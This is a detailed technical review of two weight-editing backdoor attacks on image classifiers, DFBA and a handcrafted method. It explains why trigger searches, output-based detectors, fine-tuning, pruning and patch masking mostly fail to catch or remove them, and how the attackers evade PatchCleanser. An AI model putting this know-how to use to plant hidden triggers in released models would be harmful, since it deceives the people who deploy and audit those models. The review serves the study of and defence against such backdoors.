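The paper's upper bound is correct, but it is 65,536 times the exact probability because it also counts impossible pixel values, brighter than white or darker than black. For λ = 1, Cao and colleagues give a bound of 3.13 × 10⁻⁹, while the exact calculation gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

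Assuming unit weights makes a large difference. Weights in a trained first layer are often much smaller than 1, and the probability depends on λ divided by the size of the weights. With weights of 0.1, the default λ gives the same probability as λ = 1 with unit weights, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. That is 10¹⁶ times the first figure, though still negligible.

Real images are a bigger problem for this calculation. Their pixels are not independent, and many have exactly the lowest or highest value. Most of an MNIST image, for instance, is pure black. A black patch differs from the trigger only where the trigger is white, so its distance from the trigger is the sum of the positive weights. If that sum were less than λ, the switch would turn on for every black patch, and so for nearly every MNIST image. The calculation assumes random pixels, which make an entirely black patch extremely unlikely. White areas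 cause the same problem with the negative weights.

Edges may also cause accidental activations. Many first-layer filters detect edges, and DFBA constructs its trigger to be the pattern that the chosen filter responds to most strongly. For an edge detector, that pattern is a sharp boundary between dark and light, which is common in photographs. *HAMLOCK* notes the general risk that part of a clean image resembles the trigger, and recommends a trigger that looks unlike natural images.

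Only a count on real images can show which ones activate the path, and Cao and colleagues made one for all ten of their models. Every triggered image activated the path in all ten. One clean test image activated it in the convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and no clean image did in the other nine models.

If there are no accidental activations in 10,000 images, the true rate is below 0.03% at 95% confidence. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the limit is 0.006% because the test set has 50,000 images. These results are good for the attacker, but the limits are much higher than 10⁻³⁰. A rate of 0.03% would still mean 300 accidental activations per million images. An attacker who has no images also cannot make this count before releasing the model.

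### What changes in a convolutional network

In a convolutional layer, the switch neuron is a filter, and the network applies its weights at every position in the image. The MNIST network's 5 × 5 filter is larger than the 4 × 4 patch, so the attacker sets nine of its 25 weights to zero. The edited filter compares every part of the image with the trigger, not only the lower right corner.

Because a convolutional filter moves across the image, a clean image has hundreds of chances to turn on the switch instead of one. The movement also lets the trigger work in other places. Cao and colleagues still measured a 100% success rate after changing the trigger's location, and they attribute this to the filter's movement. In a fully connected network, each weight belongs to one pixel, so the trigger would only work where the attacker put it.

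A filter can also be smaller than the patch, so the switch does not need the whole trigger. In VGG16, one of the larger networks in the experiments, each filter measures 3 × 3 and can cover only nine of the patch's sixteen pixels at a time. Nine colour pixels still contain 27 separate values, enough to make an accidental match very unlikely.

Cao and colleagues explain how weight sharing affects the attack, but they don't explain the effect of any other feature of convolutional networks. Their ResNet models normally also contain batch normalisation and skip connections, which complicate the simple scheme of one weight γ per layer. The attack worked on these models, so the implementation must handle both somehow.

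Batch normalisation rescales a filter's sums before ReLU. It subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. In a finished network these four numbers are fixed, so the operation amounts to one multiplication and one addition. The multiplication only changes the strength of the signal, but the addition can turn a zero on clean images into a nonzero value. If the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation 2, the scale 1 and the shift 0.3, a sum of 0 becomes (0 − 0.5)/2 + 0.3 = 0.05. The path would carry a signal for every clean image, and the later layers would amplify it. To prevent this, the attacker also has to edit the normalisation numbers or compensate for them in the bias.

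A skip connection adds the input of a group of layers to that group's output, channel by channel. If a path filter is at the end of such a group, the skip connection adds whatever the same channel contained before the group, even if all but one of the filter's incoming weights are zero. Clean images would activate the path if that channel contained ordinary image features. The channel must therefore already be empty on clean images, which may mean that the original network can no longer use it across several groups of layers. In that case, a backdoor would remove more of the original network in a ResNet than in VGG16, which has no skip connections. However, the measured losses do not show a clear difference. ResNet-18 lost slightly more accuracy than VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and slightly less on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs.

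### Accuracy and success

The attack success rate was 100% for all ten models. The table gives their clean accuracy before and after the edit.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 96.49% | 95.51% | 0.98 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 99.03% | 99.01% | 0.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 81.30% | 81.01% | 0.29 |
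| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 90.09% | 89.55% | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 92.22% | 91.67% | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 92.16% | 91.33% | 0.83 |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 95.83% | 95.76% | 0.07 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 96.74% | 96.70% | 0.04 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 73.51% | 2.62 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 77.38% | 74.70% | 2.68 |

These losses come from the neurons that the attacker overwrote, not from false alarms, since almost no clean image activated the path. The fully connected MNIST network has only 32 hidden neurons, and after losing one of them it classified about 100 fewer images correctly out of 10,000.

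The ImageNet models lost the most accuracy, about 1,300 correct answers in 50,000. Cao and colleagues suspect that a randomly chosen neuron is more likely to matter on a more complex task. Most of the damage may occur in the first layer, where an important filter is hard to replace because every later layer depends on it. In *HAMLOCK*, altering a single first-layer neuron lowered ImageNet accuracy from 71.6% to 69.3% for VGG-16 and from 65.6% to 63.7% for ResNet-18. These losses are nearly as large as DFBA's, without any edits to later layers, though Cao and colleagues used different networks.

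Without images, a DFBA attacker cannot run the ablation test that would identify such filters, and has to guess which ones they are. Accuracy figures for standard ImageNet networks are public, so someone who tests a downloaded copy could notice a drop of 2.6 points.

Cao and colleagues fixed the random seed at 0 in all experiments, so their results do not show how much the attack's success depends on the choice of neurons. The *HAMLOCK* figures are averages over five runs with negligible spread. If those runs used different neurons, the choice matters little, at least in the first layer.

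The edit is fast because it involves no training or measurements. Without a graphics processor, it took less than a second for every model. With one, it took 0.065 seconds for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and 0.073 seconds for ResNet-101, a much larger network. Cao and colleagues report that an earlier attack, which fine-tunes the model on images unrelated to its task, needed over five minutes for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and over 50 minutes for VGG16 on ImageNet.

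### How much the settings matter

Cao and colleagues varied λ, γ and the trigger on MNIST. The success rate stayed high for all values of λ they tried, up to 2, because any positive λ makes triggered images activate the path. Clean accuracy fell once λ was too large, which follows from Lemma 1. The distance between a patch and the trigger cannot exceed the sum of the weights' absolute values, so if λ is larger than that sum, every image activates the path. For sixteen weights of 0.1, the sum is 1.6.

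As γ increased, the success rate rose and then levelled off. In the four-layer network with λ = 0.1, a γ of 2 adds only 0.8 to the target logit and subtracts 0.8 from the others, which is often too little to change the answer. With a γ of 8, both changes are 51. A small λ keeps the path off on clean images, and a large γ makes up for the weak signal.

The attack also reached 100% success with a trigger of only 2 × 2 pixels. A trigger this small is more likely to be activated by accident. For random images and unit weights, the probability is 0.1⁴/4!, or about four in a million, at each position. Clean accuracy still remained high in the experiment.

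A further test shows that the edited weights are essential. Cao and colleagues optimised a 2 × 2 patch as a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change meant to make an unedited classifier choose the target class for any image. Its success rate was 9.84%, about the share of zeros among MNIST's test images, so the patch had almost no effect.

### DFBA and the handcrafted attack on the same network

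Cao and colleagues also carried out the handcrafted attack themselves, to compare it with DFBA on MNIST before any defence acts.

| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | 96.49% | 95.29% | 94.59% |
| DFBA | 96.49% | 95.51% | 100% |

The starting accuracy is identical to that of their fully connected MNIST network, so the comparison probably used that network and tested no convolutional filters. If so, DFBA's backdoor path consists of a single hidden neuron. The two attacks differ in clean accuracy by 22 images out of 10,000, which is too small a difference to rank them from one model each.

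The difference in success rate is too large to be chance, but it may not reflect a weakness of the handcrafted method. Hong and colleagues reported a 100% success rate on MNIST with a fully connected network that also had 32 hidden neurons. They used at most 250 images, while Cao and colleagues used 10,000, so a lack of data cannot explain the lower figure. The handcrafted attack requires many decisions, and Cao and colleagues may have made less effective ones. DFBA leaves much less to the attacker's judgement, so its results should be easier to reproduce.

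## Why did searches for a trigger miss these backdoors?

Some detectors examine a model's outputs on a set of images, or how those outputs shift when an image changes slightly, but not its weights or internal activations. Of these, the most successful on ordinary backdoors try to reconstruct the trigger. *Gradient Shaping*, by Zhu, Tang and colleagues, reports that such methods won nine of the eleven rounds of TrojAI, a competition in detecting backdoored models.

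### How Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger

Both research groups tested the trigger search from *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues. A patch that makes a clean network read every digit as a 0 has to change a large part of the image, but in a network with a backdoor for 0, a patch the size of the trigger is enough. For each class, the defender therefore computes the smallest patch that makes the network assign images of all other classes to it, then checks whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest.

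The defender doesn't know the trigger's shape, position or colours, so the search varies both the mask m and the pattern Δ in the formula x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ. Mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which allows gradual changes. For each class t, the search minimises

loss(t, f(x′)) + c|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's output, and the loss is small if the network assigns x′ to class t. The term |m| is the sum of the mask values, which measures the size of the patch in pixels, and c sets how much size counts. The search adjusts c as it goes, so that the final patch works on more than 99% of the images. It uses backpropagation to move the mask values and pattern pixels in small steps that lower the total.

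For a digit reader this produces ten patch sizes. The defender takes their median, and then the median distance of the ten sizes from it, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a class is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

An index above 2 marks an outlier, and only unusually small patches suggest a backdoor. Suppose nine classes need patches of 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85 and 90 pixels, while class 0 needs 15. The median is 73.5 and the MAD is 7.5, so class 0 has an index of 5.3. If class 0 needed 55 pixels, its index would be 1.7 and the model would not be flagged, even though class 0 had the smallest patch.

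Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the search on six models backdoored by training on triggered images. All six had an index above 3, while the clean versions were all below 2. For a 16-pixel trigger on MNIST, the search found a patch of size 12 in the same place.

Searching for a trigger works only if the trigger is small, works on nearly every image, and can be found by a gradient search. Hong and colleagues evaded this method with larger triggers and with triggers that sometimes fail. DFBA's triggers are small and always work, but the gradient search doesn't find them.

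### Larger and less reliable triggers

Hong and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse only on their MNIST models, using checkerboard triggers of different sizes and five runs per model. Their MNIST network is fully connected, so the test did not cover edited convolutional filters.

With checkerboards larger than 12 × 12 pixels, Neural Cleanse flagged the model in at most 10% of runs, and the attack success rate stayed above 98%. The low detection rate probably has little to do with handcrafting. A 12 × 12 patch covers 18% of an MNIST image, and Wang, Yao and colleagues had already found that Neural Cleanse could detect poisoned triggers on MNIST only up to that size. Beyond it, the patch required to make the model predict the target class is about as large as the patch required for other classes. The limit depends on the task. On a face recognition network with 1,283 classes, they detected triggers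 covering up to 39% of the image, so an attacker would need a very conspicuous trigger to evade detection.

A smaller trigger can also escape detection if it fails on some images. The detection rate was zero for an 8 × 8 checkerboard with a success rate of 93%. The search looks for a patch that works on more than 99% of images, so it presumably has to enlarge the patch to cover the images on which the trigger fails. A defender could lower this threshold. Wang, Yao and colleagues say their detection results are not sensitive to the 99% figure, but Hong and colleagues used the original settings, so it is unclear whether the search would have detected their backdoor with a threshold of 90%.

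Evasion lowered the success rate much more with the usual 4 × 4 trigger. Hong and colleagues report a reduction of 46%, although elsewhere they put it at 10–30%. A 46% reduction would leave the trigger working only a little more than half the time. An attacker who can try again after a failure may accept that, but the backdoor is much weaker than the one in the paper's main results.

### DFBA and Neural Cleanse

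Cao and colleagues trained five clean MNIST classifiers, put a DFBA backdoor into each, and let Neural Cleanse use the whole training set to search for a trigger. Neural Cleanse flagged none of them. The researchers report the same result for five backdoored CIFAR-10 models.

For comparison, the DFBA paper reports that Neural Cleanse detects the handcrafted attack 100% of the time, a figure it took from a graph by Hong and colleagues rather than from its own measurements. That figure can only apply to handcrafted models without the adjustments described above, since those adjustments brought the detection rate down to zero in Hong and colleagues' experiments. So DFBA evades Neural Cleanse with a small, fully reliable trigger, while the handcrafted attack needs a larger or less reliable one to do the same.

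With only five models, a detector that catches none could still have a true detection rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Pooling both datasets lowers this limit to 26%, if the detection rate is the same for both. Cao and colleagues also don't report Neural Cleanse's results on the clean classifiers, and they give an anomaly index for only one backdoored model, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a variant of DFBA that replaces the telltale zero weights with small random numbers. Its index was 1.138, well below the threshold of 2. More such scores would have shown how far below the threshold the other models fell.

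### Why the gradient leads nowhere

The small number of models matters less because the result has a clear cause. When the weighted distance between the patch and the trigger is greater than λ, DFBA's switch neuron outputs zero, and small changes to the pixels leave it at zero, so the gradient through the neuron is exactly zero too. The next table shows this for the toy neuron with weights 2, −1 and 1.5, the trigger (1, 0, 1) and λ = 0.1. The last column gives the change in output per unit of brightness for each pixel.

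| Patch | Weighted distance | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.25 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Similar to the trigger (0.8, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.65 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Almost the trigger (0.98, 0.02, 0.99) | 0.075 | 0.025 | 2, −1, 1.5 |

From the mid-grey patch, the search would have to make the first and third pixels brighter and the second darker. The neuron's gradient does not indicate these changes, even when the patch is most of the way to the trigger. It points towards the trigger only in the last row, when the search has practically found it. Starting again from many random patches would hardly help, because a random 4 × 4 patch almost never activates the switch.

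For class 0, the search follows the gradients of the rest of the network to a patch that makes images look like zeros in the ordinary way, as it would on the pruned classifier. That patch should be about as large as the patches for the other classes, so the outlier rule should not flag it. Cao and colleagues give the same explanation informally and state a version of it as a proposition about gradient-based defences, whose conditions need separate attention.

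The target logit changes very steeply around the few patches that activate the switch. In the four-layer network with γ = 10, the layers after the switch multiply its output by 1,000 before it reaches the target logit. With a weight of 2, changing one pixel by one step out of 255 would move that logit by about 8. A search that came near the trigger could therefore jump over it. Zhu and colleagues say gradient-based trigger search has this weakness in general, because large steps overshoot a narrow target, while small steps take very long and are more likely to end at some other solution.

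They also measured the "trigger effective radius" of existing attacks, which is the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that stops the backdoor from working, averaged over many images. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with ten clean and ten backdoored models for each, Neural Cleanse was better at detecting attacks with a larger radius. The radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in detection performance (r² = 0.60).

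Neither DFBA nor the handcrafted attack was among the ten, but we can estimate DFBA's radius. The smallest change to the trigger that turns off the switch has length λ/|w|, where |w| is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. With λ = 0.1, this is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for sixteen weights of size 0.1, and 0.025 for sixteen weights of size 1. A random 4 × 4 patch is typically about 2.3 away from the trigger, so the search starts at roughly ten to a hundred times the radius.

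Backdoors learned in training usually react to a much wider range of patterns, which makes a search easier because it only has to find one that works. In two face recognition models, Wang, Yao and colleagues recovered working patches that were less than a sixth of the size of the real triggers and lay elsewhere in the image. DFBA's edited weights give it a narrow trigger by construction, but an attacker can also get one by poisoning. Zhu and colleagues added training images that carry a slightly wrong trigger but keep their correct label, so that the network learns to ignore near misses. Their backdoors evaded Neural Cleanse and three other trigger searches.

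The handcrafted attack is less extreme than DFBA. Hong and colleagues set the guard bias so that a path neuron activates only if its input is more than one to three standard deviations above the clean average. If the inputs are normally distributed, about 16% of clean images would still activate the neuron at one standard deviation, and 0.1% at three. At the 16% rate, a search that uses thousands of images would get a usable gradient from many of them. This may be why the plain 4 × 4 handcrafted trigger was detectable and DFBA's was not.

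One of DFBA's results does not fit this explanation. Cao and colleagues built a variant to resist pruning, in which clean images also activate the backdoor path, though much more weakly than triggered ones. The gradient through the path is therefore not zero, but Neural Cleanse again flagged none of five models. They don't explain why. The search may have overshot because the variant uses very large first-layer weights, but they did not test this.

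### Judging a model by its answers

MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) classifies a model by its outputs instead of searching for a trigger. The defender first trains many small models, some clean and some backdoored, and runs each on the same set of query images. A second classifier, the meta-classifier, then learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones using their concatenated outputs. During this process, the defender also adjusts the query images to make the two groups easier to separate. To examine a suspicious model, the defender runs it on the query images and passes its outputs to the meta-classifier.

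This can work only if a backdoor changes the classifier's answers to images without the trigger, and the changes resemble those in the examples. Poisoning plausibly causes such changes, since training on triggered images can shift weights throughout the network. A classifier backdoored with DFBA gives the same answers as the pruned classifier, as long as no query activates the backdoor path.

Cao and colleagues tested MNTD on ten backdoored MNIST networks, five fully connected and five convolutional, and on five more models on CIFAR-10. It detected none of the fifteen. As with Neural Cleanse, they report no false alarm rate. They also don't report whether their copy of MNTD could detect an ordinary poisoned model. A faulty detector that labelled every model clean would have given the same results, so the argument about the silent path is stronger evidence than this experiment.

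Hong and colleagues did not test MNTD, but they report that a different detector, which needs no data, failed to flag their convolutional CIFAR-10 models. They don't give scores or the number of models tested. Those models come from the meet-in-the-middle variant, so the test again provides no evidence about edited filters.

### Recovering triggers from adversarial examples

Another group of tests uses adversarial examples, which a defender makes by changing an image in small steps that increase the network's error. In a poisoned network, these changes sometimes resemble the trigger, because the trigger is an easy way to cause an error.

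Hong and colleagues computed such examples for 16 test images per model, in 100 steps each. For convolutional networks, they added a denoiser, which steers the search towards visible patterns. They then cut out the 4 × 4 patch where a trigger would be, pasted it onto every test image, and counted how many images the network assigned to the target class.

| Network | Dataset | Success of recovered patch, poisoned models | Success of recovered patch, handcrafted models |
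|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SVHN | 70–97% | 18–19% |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 44–91% | 13% |
| Convolutional | SVHN | 44–47% | 20–23% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 14–18% | 15–16% |

In the fully connected networks, the recovered patches usually worked well on the poisoned models but barely worked on the handcrafted ones. The difference was large for all six triggers. On CIFAR-10, a patch would be expected to succeed 10% of the time without any backdoor.

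The evidence from convolutional networks is much weaker. On CIFAR-10, the method failed on both poisoned and handcrafted models, so that result doesn't show that handcrafted backdoors are harder to detect. On SVHN, the method worked about twice as well on poisoned models as on handcrafted ones, but this comparison, the only one of these to involve handcrafted filters, used just two models of each kind. The results table also lists a success rate of 44–47% for the poisoned SVHN models, while the accompanying text gives about 27%. If 27% is correct, there is hardly any difference between the poisoned and handcrafted models on SVHN.

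### Errors that lean towards the target class

If a network has learned a shortcut to one class, it may misclassify adversarial examples as that class more often than as others. A defender could check for this without knowing the trigger. Hong and colleagues trained 20 clean models for SVHN and 20 for CIFAR-10, and for each dataset backdoored ten by poisoning and ten by hand. They made adversarial examples from the entire test set and counted how often the networks chose each wrong class.

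Only the poisoned models were biased towards the target class. This result is better supported than most of the others because it comes from ten models of each kind per dataset. It is also easy to explain, because the handcrafted path has to stay inactive on ordinary images, so slight changes to those images should rarely activate it. However, Hong and colleagues show the distributions only as a chart for CIFAR-10 and don't say which type of network they used, so we can't be confident that the result came from convolutional networks.

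The handcrafted models also classified adversarial examples more accurately than the poisoned ones. The gap ranged from 4 percentage points on a convolutional SVHN network to 47 on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network (62% versus 15%). Hong and colleagues warn that a user could mistake this higher accuracy for a sign that the model is trustworthy. They don't list the original networks' scores, so it is unclear whether the edits made the models more robust or poisoning made them less robust.

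### Curvature of the loss

The last of these tests compares the curvature of the network's loss, or error, on clean and triggered images. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue measures the curvature in the direction in which the loss bends most, and it is typically large at the end of training. If a network has also learned a backdoor through training, this value should be about as large on triggered images as on clean ones.

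A defender needs triggered images to make this comparison, so they must already know the trigger. The test may help confirm a suspicion, but a defender cannot use it to search for an unknown backdoor. Hong and colleagues ran it only on fully connected networks, averaging over 100 random samples of 128 images. Each cell gives the curvature on clean images, then on triggered ones.

| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned | Handcrafted | Handcrafted, after fine-tuning |
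|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 2.4 / 0.8 | 2.6 / 0.01 | 2.2 / 0.3 |
| MNIST, checkerboard | 2.8 / 2.9 | 1.3 / 0.8 | 2.4 / 2.5 |
| SVHN, square | 30.9 / 15.3 | 33.9 / 17.9 | 33.5 / 12.1 |
| SVHN, checkerboard | 32.8 / 33.0 | 34.1 / 10.6 | 34.1 / 11.7 |
| SVHN, random | 35.7 / 10.4 | 33.8 / 1.2 | 33.9 / 4.2 |

In four of the five cases, triggered images had lower curvature in the handcrafted model than in the poisoned one. The exception was the square trigger on SVHN. Hong and colleagues suspect this is because similar squares already occur in the training images, and note that an attacker could choose another trigger.

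The test is not very good at recognising poisoning either. Of the five poisoned models, only the two with the checkerboard have similar curvature on clean and triggered images, as predicted. In the other three, the curvature on triggered images is at most half of that on clean images. The measurements are also noisy. For the handcrafted SVHN model with the square, the average is 17.9 and the standard deviation is 49.6. Fine-tuning the model before the test can help the defender. After fine-tuning, the handcrafted MNIST model with the checkerboard had values of 2.4 and 2.5, which would indicate a backdoor under the rule. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning before the test could make detection more effective, but point out that it did not help in every case.

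### Covering parts of the image

Test-time defences have an advantage over all these searches because the attacker supplies the trigger in the input. PatchCleanser covers a small area of an incoming image, runs the classifier, and repeats this with the cover in other places. If the cover hides the trigger, the label changes back to the correct one, and the disagreement between labels shows that the result depended on one small area. The method provably prevents triggers below a certain size from changing the final label.

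Cao and colleagues tested this defense against DFBA on ImageNet, covering 1% of the image. It reduced a small trigger's success rate to that of random guessing. It was the only one of the detectors and filters they tried that clearly worked against the standard attack. The silent path does not protect the attack here, because the path has to become active for the attack to succeed.

Cao and colleagues then found two ways around the cover. One is a trigger of 31 × 31 pixels, about 1.9% of the image, which is too large for the cover to hide. The other is two copies of the 4 × 4 trigger in different corners, because a single cover leaves one of them visible. Both had a 100% success rate. The second method needs no extra edit to the model, because both copies activate the same path. A defender could use a larger cover or several at once, but this would hide more of each ordinary image. Cao and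 colleagues did not test DFBA against either option.

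## Why did retraining and pruning leave the backdoors in place?

A defender who can't find a trigger can still try to destroy any backdoor a model may contain, usually by fine-tuning, pruning or adding small disturbances to the weights. Both research groups tested such methods, and the backdoors survived most of the tests. A major reason is that training does not change a neuron that never responds to the training images.

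### Why a silent neuron does not learn

Let z = Σwᵢxᵢ + b be the sum inside a neuron and a = ReLU(z) its output. For each training image, backpropagation calculates a number e, which is how much the loss would change if the neuron's output rose slightly. The gradient for one of its incoming weights is then

∂loss/∂wᵢ = e · s · xᵢ,

where s is 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative. Fine-tuning subtracts this gradient, multiplied by a small learning rate, from the weight. If z is negative for every clean image, s is always 0 and the weight never moves, however many epochs (passes through the data) the defender runs. The bias has the gradient e · s, so it doesn't move either. A weight that carries the neuron's output to the next layer has a gradient proportional to a, which is also zero.

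The toy switch neuron has weights 2, −1 and 1.5 and a bias of −3.4. The clean patch (0.8, 0.1, 0.9) gives z = −0.55. Because z is negative, all the neuron's updates are zero. If z had been positive, with e = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, one step would have changed the weights by 0.004, 0.0005 and 0.0045.

In DFBA, this protects the whole backdoor path. The later neurons in the path have zero bias and receive only zeros on clean images, so their sums are exactly zero. ReLU has no derivative at zero, but common training software uses 0. Cao and colleagues state as a proposition that fine-tuning on images that do not activate the path leaves its parameters unchanged. The rest of the network does change, but a logit advantage of 200 for class 0 is large enough that the backdoor can still work after considerable changes.

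The argument covers only changes that come from gradients. Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step. Cao and colleagues don't mention it. If weight decay shrinks the biases too, the trigger's signal becomes a little weaker. But some recipes exempt biases, and then weight decay can disable the toy neuron. Its trigger produces a weighted sum of 3.5 against a bias of −3.4, so shrinking the weights by 3% permanently stops the trigger from activating it. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a common decay setting of 0.0005, that takes about 6,000 steps, or a dozen epochs on MNIST in batches of 128.

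Batch normalisation can also change without gradients. During training, most implementations recalculate the mean and standard deviation from each batch of images. A path that relies on edited normalisation values could then start to respond to clean images, and its weights would no longer be protected from retraining.

### The guard bias is only approximate

The handcrafted attack of Hong and colleagues uses the same principle, but it has to estimate from sample images where to set the threshold. If a path neuron's activations on clean images have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the guard bias is

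b = −μ − kσ,

with k between roughly 1 and 3. The next table shows the effect of k if the activations are normally distributed, equally spread on clean and triggered images, and just reach the required separation of 0.99.

| k | Clean images that still activate the neuron | Average output on clean images, compared with k = 0 | Triggered images that fail to activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | almost none |
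| 1 | 16% | 21% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Every clean image that still activates the neuron gives its weights a nonzero gradient. In an epoch of 10,000 images, about 1,600 do so with k = 1 and about 13 with k = 3. A larger k slows the damage from fine-tuning but makes the trigger less reliable.

Silencing the neurons just before the last layer zeroes only the gradients that travel back through those neurons. Hong and colleagues argue that this is enough because the gradients for earlier layers will then be zero as well. But in their convolutional SVHN network, an edited filter feeds all 256 neurons of the fully connected layer, and only about 8 to 26 of those are on the backdoor path. The others still send gradients back to the filter, so fine-tuning can change it.

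They also say that fine-tuning must eventually remove the backdoor, since in the limit it amounts to training from scratch. This is plausible for a handcrafted backdoor, which receives some gradient. It doesn't follow for a path that is exactly silent, because every update to that path is zero, however long fine-tuning runs.

### What fine-tuning did to the backdoors

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned twelve of their handcrafted models for five epochs on the whole test set, and did the same with the poisoned models they had made for comparison. The table shows attack success rates before and after fine-tuning.

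| Network and dataset | Triggers | Poisoned, before | Poisoned, after | Handcrafted, before | Handcrafted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2 | 100% | 99–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fully connected, SVHN | 3 | 93–100% | 91–99% | 96–100% | 95–100% |
| Small convolutional, SVHN | 2 | 96–98% | 97% | 99–100% | 97–98% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 98–100% | 82–96% | 96–100% | 88–95% |
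| Inception-ResNet, faces | 1 | 97% | 94% | 99% | 98% |

The paper reports that the backdoor's success rate fell by at most about 11 points in handcrafted models and 16 in poisoned ones. The results tables match the 16-point figure, but the largest fall they show for a handcrafted model is 9 points, from 97% to 88%. After fine-tuning, the handcrafted model had the higher success rate in nine of the twelve comparisons, the poisoned model had the higher rate in one, and the two tied in the other two.

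Five epochs of fine-tuning barely affected the handcrafted backdoors, and it barely affected the poisoned ones either, except on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the two models with edited filters each fell by two points, while one of their poisoned counterparts lost a point and the other gained one. Both kinds of backdoor survived, but there is no sign that editing filters by hand makes a backdoor harder to remove by fine-tuning than poisoning does.

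Fine-tuning sometimes restored a handcrafted model's clean accuracy to that of the original network. Hong and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore fine-tune the model before handing it over, to repair the damage from the edit. But they fine-tuned on the test images and mention no other images for measuring accuracy. If they measured it on those same images, the gain may be overstated.

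Cao and colleagues gave the defender more data, the entire MNIST training set. The handcrafted attack's success rate fell as the number of epochs increased, while DFBA's stayed high, as the gradient argument predicts when only the handcrafted attack's path leaks.

Cao and colleagues report the same ranking on CIFAR-10. DFBA kept a 100% success rate after both fine-tuning and fine-pruning, while the handcrafted attack's rate was 88% after fine-tuning and 84% after fine-pruning. Both handcrafted figures are identical to the ones Hong and colleagues published for their checkerboard trigger. Cao and colleagues may have copied them, as they did with the Neural Cleanse result. If so, the two attacks probably weren't tested on the same network or with the same amount of fine-tuning.

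### Noise and clipping

A defender can also disturb the weights without any training. Adding random noise to every weight should erase a backdoor that consists of many tiny changes, and clipping, which limits every weight to a maximum size, should erase one that depends on a few huge weights. Hong and colleagues increased each disturbance until clean accuracy fell by 5%, then measured the attack success rate.

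| Network and dataset | Models | Success rate after noise | Success rate after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three datasets | 8 | 98–100% | 86–99% |
| Small convolutional, SVHN | 2 | 98–99% | 88–90% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 98–100% | 97–100% |
| Inception-ResNet, faces | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The body of the paper claims over 98% for both methods, but for clipping the appendix shows a minimum of 86%.

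Hong and colleagues made the weights along the backdoor's path as large as their limit for each layer allowed. Large weights resist noise better because the same disturbance changes them proportionally less. But clipping reduces the largest weights first, which would explain why it harmed the backdoor more than noise did. Even so, the rest of the network degraded before the backdoor did.

Cao and colleagues tested neither method on DFBA, and there is reason to think that both would work better there. In the four-layer MNIST network, three weights of 10 amplify the signal from 0.1 to 100. Clipping all weights to 1 would leave the signal at 0.1, which is far too weak to change an answer. The ordinary weights of such a small network are usually well below 1, so the defender would lose little. (The amplifying weights in deeper networks are closer to 1, and clipping would have to be tighter.)

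Noise can disable the switch neuron because the neuron's sum on triggered images is only 0.1 above zero. If eight trigger pixels are white and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is added to their weights and the bias, the sum shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.15. In about one in four draws of the noise, the switch would then stay off for every triggered image. Only an experiment could show whether a network would tolerate that much noise.

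### Pruning and the handcrafted attack

A neuron that never responds to clean images survives fine-tuning, but a defender can delete it without reducing accuracy on those images. Fine-pruning relies on this. The defender records how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds to clean images, then deletes filters one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy has dropped by a set amount. The defender then fine-tunes the remaining network.

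Hong and colleagues tested fine-pruning on six convolutional models of each kind, with an accuracy loss of 5%.

| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned, before | Poisoned, after | Handcrafted, before | Handcrafted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, checkerboard | 96% | 69% | 100% | 96% |
| SVHN, random | 98% | 80% | 99% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, square | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 98% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
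| CIFAR-10, random | 99% | 96% | 96% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 100% | 98% | 100% | 81% |

No handcrafted backdoor fell below 81%, so the defence failed in every case. Compared with backdoors made by poisoning, the handcrafted ones did better on SVHN, by 9 and 27 points, but worse on CIFAR-10, by 5 to 17 points.

Hong and colleagues don't explain why the SVHN and CIFAR-10 results differ, but they built the two sets of models differently, which may be the reason. For SVHN, they pruned the network themselves after inserting a filter, and if that removed the filter, they put it somewhere else. The CIFAR-10 models come from the meet-in-the-middle variant, which inserts no filters, so they had none to test this way. That variant's optimised trigger may also act mainly through filters that are barely active on clean images, which pruning removes first.

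The SVHN result is therefore evidence about an attacker who knows the defence and can practise against it. That assumption is realistic for a published defence, but the comparison with poisoning is uneven because nobody adapted the poisoned models in the same way.

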